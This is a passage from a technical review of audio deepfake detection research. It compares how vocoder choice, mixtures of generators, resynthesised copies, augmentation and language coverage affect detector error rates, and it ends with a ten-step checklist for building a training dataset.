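Augmentation gave mixed results when Garg and colleagues added two kinds of RawBoost distortion to the HiFi-GAN training clips. Additive noise lowered the EER on Japanese speech from 1.2% to 0.8% and on audiobooks from 9.1% to 8.4%, but it raised the EER on the other four sources, most of all on Mandarin, from 10.7% to 15.7%. A combination of filtering and impulsive noise lowered the EER only on Mandarin and raised it on podcasts from 8.4% to 12.0%. Garg and colleagues had expected these distortions to help with podcasts and YouTube, where microphone and compression effects are common. The versions of the detector were trained for different numbers of passes through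 the data, so the distortions may not account for every difference.

### Do the three studies conflict?

The 9.1% for HiFi-GAN is the best of seven results, and Garg and colleagues identified HiFi-GAN as the best vocoder from test results on ShiftySpeech. Picking one of the seven vocoders at random would have given an expected EER of 18.1%, compared with an average of 14.2% for the seven mixtures. A mixture was therefore the better choice for a developer without test results.

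Differences in training settings may also explain some of the gap between 9.1% and about 14%. The single-vocoder detectors made 20 passes through their data, while the detectors trained on mixtures made 50 passes at a tenth of the learning rate. The mixtures probably also contained several synthetic clips for each genuine one, because all the vocoders had processed the same human recordings.

Garg and colleagues suspect that detectors trained on older, poorer vocoders learn shortcuts that don't work on newer ones. This is plausible, but a detector trained on a mixture without WaveGlow, by far the worst vocoder to train on, still had an EER of 13.8%. Training on a mixture of several good, recent vocoders would test the idea better.

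HiFi-GAN was also not the best training data for detecting every kind of fake. Some newer vocoders, including BigVGAN, build on its design, which may have helped the detector trained on HiFi-GAN detect their fakes. On Vocos, which works differently, that detector's EER averaged 22.5% over the six sources, while the detectors trained on the seven mixtures all averaged between 18.4% and 19.6%.

The mixture also did better on speech from complete text-to-speech systems. The detector trained on HiFi-GAN copies had an EER of 28.4% on Grad-TTS and 24.5% on VITS, while the one trained on a mixture without WaveGlow had EERs of 23.4% and 20.5%. Both were trained only on resynthesised human speech, so their training data contained none of the mistakes that a text-to-speech system makes before the vocoder stage.

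Another experiment by Garg and colleagues directly supports adding generators to the training data. They trained detectors on vocoders published up to 2018, then up to 2019, 2020 and 2021, and tested them on later ones. The EER on vocoders from 2023 fell at each step, from 7.2% to 2.8%, 1.7% and 1.4%. For vocoders from 2022, they report a fall from 18.4% to 8.4%, but the 18.4% seems to be a copying error, because their detailed results for the same detector imply about 38%. That would make the benefit of newer training data much larger. Training on HiFi-GAN alone still worked slightly better than training on the largest mixture, though the training settings again differed.

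All three studies report results on In-the-Wild with the 300-million-parameter version of XLS-R:

| Study | Training data | EER on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | HiFi-GAN copies, five detectors combined | 5.7% |
| Yi and colleagues | 53 generators, 94 hours | 2.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | At most 100 clips per group, 40 hours | 1.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 12 datasets, 6,400 hours | 1.2% |

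In these comparisons, detectors trained on varied data transfer much better, although the classifiers and training settings also differ, and some of the larger pools contain celebrity recordings like those in In-the-Wild. Garg and colleagues show that training on one well-chosen vocoder can work better than training on six of mixed quality, but they don't show that variety is harmful in general.

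### Human speech passed through a vocoder or diffusion model

Resynthesised speech is popular as training material because it is easy to produce and closely matches the original recording. Each copy has the same speaker, words, pauses and microphone as the original, so a detector has fewer accidental clues to learn from. But the quality of the copy affects what the detector learns.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed both human and synthetic training clips from ASVspoof 2019 LA through four systems and labelled all the copies synthetic. They added these copies to the original training data of a detector with XLS-R, whose weights they kept fixed, and AASIST. SemantiCodec, the diffusion-based system, reduces speech to codes and uses a diffusion model to rebuild it. DiffSSD consists mainly of speech from diffusion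 models. The EERs are averages of three runs:

| Copies added to the training data | In-the-Wild | DiffSSD | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| HiFi-GAN | 23.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% |
| DAC | 39.5% | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 23.0% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| SemantiCodec | 18.2% | 14.5% | 12.2% |

Cheng and colleagues write that the diffusion copies improved results on every test, but the EER on In-the-Wild rose slightly. Changes to the detector itself, including one that pushes human clips and their copies further apart, later reduced the average EER to 8.2% and the In-the-Wild EER to 9.2%.

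HiFi-GAN, the best vocoder in ShiftySpeech, made transfer worse here. The two experiments differ in their human speech, test sets and training methods, so neither gives a general ranking of vocoders. Cheng and colleagues also found that some gains were narrow. EnCodec copies reduced the EER on EnCodec fakes from 25.4% to 7.2%. DAC copies helped with DAC fakes but raised the EER on another codec's fakes from 29.0% to 69.1%.

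Copies made with neural codecs also carry the risk of false alarms that Abdullah and colleagues' tests suggested. Copies seem most useful when added to speech from complete text-to-speech and voice conversion systems, with a separate check for false alarms on compressed human speech.

### Language coverage

Of the 39 datasets that Staněk and colleagues examined, 25 contain only one language, usually English or Chinese. Marek, Kawa and Syga, in *Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?*, tested how much this matters in eight European languages. They started with detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA and trained them further on either the target language alone or the seven other languages. For most languages, they used VITS and the Griffin-Lim algorithm for the additional training and two versions of XTTS for testing, then swapped them, so the test generators were always absent from the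 additional training. These are the EERs of a pretrained detector and a small one without pretraining:

| Language | XLS-R, English only | Plus target language | Plus seven others | LFCC with AASIST, English only | Plus target language | Plus seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.8% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Italian | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
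| Russian | 15.7% | 3.6% | 22.6% | 22.8% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Ukrainian | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A little training speech in the target language usually helped more than a larger amount in the other seven languages. It could not replace the English training, since detectors trained from scratch on one language mostly did much worse. The human recordings in the target language came from the same audiobook collection as the test recordings, so the gain may come partly from familiar readers and recording conditions.

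*HISPASpoof* (Risques, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger reasons to separate language from source. It introduces a Spanish dataset with six accents and six generators. A small CNN using spectrograms had an EER of 43.2% on the dataset's test set after training on English and 0.7% after training on the Spanish data. The training data included neither of the two test generators, but it did include XTTS v2, a close relative of one of them, XTTS v1. On the Spanish part of ODSS, the same network's EER was 17.1%.

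On the Spanish part of ODSS, the pretrained detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 18.0% after training on English and 43.6% after training on HISPASpoof, which is Spanish. Training on Spanish speech thus made it less accurate on other Spanish speech than training on English did, so source and generator must have mattered more than language here.

Garg and colleagues kept the generator the same and changed the language. A detector trained on Chinese speech from XTTS had an EER between 0.2% and 5.4% on XTTS speech in Polish, Italian, French, German and Spanish, and 11.5% in Russian. An unfamiliar language can therefore cause errors, but far fewer when the detector was trained on the same generator.

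### How far the results apply to CNN–BiLSTM detectors

None of the three main studies trained a detector without pretraining, so their advice may not apply to a network like CRNN32 or LCNN-LSTM. A small network without pretraining probably needs training data from more speakers and sources than XLS-R does, so recordings of four audiobook readers would be a poor training set for it.

Evidence from small networks fits this view but is limited. When Müller and colleagues added more ASVspoof generators and speakers but kept the same source of human recordings, RawNet2's EER on In-the-Wild barely changed. Training on the much more varied AUDETER data did improve RawNet2, but far less than it improved the pretrained detectors. Small networks can benefit from matching data, as the Spanish CNN did, but its result on ODSS shows that little of the benefit may carry over to another collection.

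### A checklist for building a dataset

1. Set aside the test data first. Reserve whole generators together with their close relatives, and whole collections of human speech. Check that the reserved collections share no human recordings with the training data.

2. Collect human speech from several kinds of setting before adding more from one. If the detector will check phone calls and interviews, both belong in the genuine class. Ten more audiobook readers add less than one new recording situation.

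3. Make fakes from every human source, and include human clips from every source of fakes. Otherwise the detector can use the source itself as a clue, as it could in the 63,000-clip composite.

4. Choose generators with different designs. Several versions of one vocoder count for little. Include complete text-to-speech and voice conversion as well as resynthesised speech, and add recent systems regularly.

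5. Start with roughly 500 to 2,500 clips for each combination of source and generator. Huang and colleagues gained little or nothing from higher caps. Those figures come from a pool with many combinations and a pretrained detector, so a small network or a dataset with few generators may need more.

6. Give both classes the same silence, loudness, file formats and compression. Where possible, apply each random distortion equally often to human and synthetic clips.

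7. Include the languages in which people will use the detector, with both human and synthetic speech in each. A language that appears only among the fakes would become another accidental clue.

8. Test each kind of augmentation separately. An improvement in the average can hide a loss on podcasts or on one language.

9. Use validation data with unfamiliar generators and human sources to choose the settings and threshold. Validation clips from the training datasets favour detectors that have overfitted to them. Keep the final test data out of these decisions.

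10. Record the source, speaker, language, generator, version, date and processing of every clip. Staněk and colleagues found that nine of the 39 datasets used only one synthesis tool or didn't name their tools, and that fewer than half reported how many women and men they included. Without these labels, later researchers can't hold out a generator or find out which speakers a detector flags most often.
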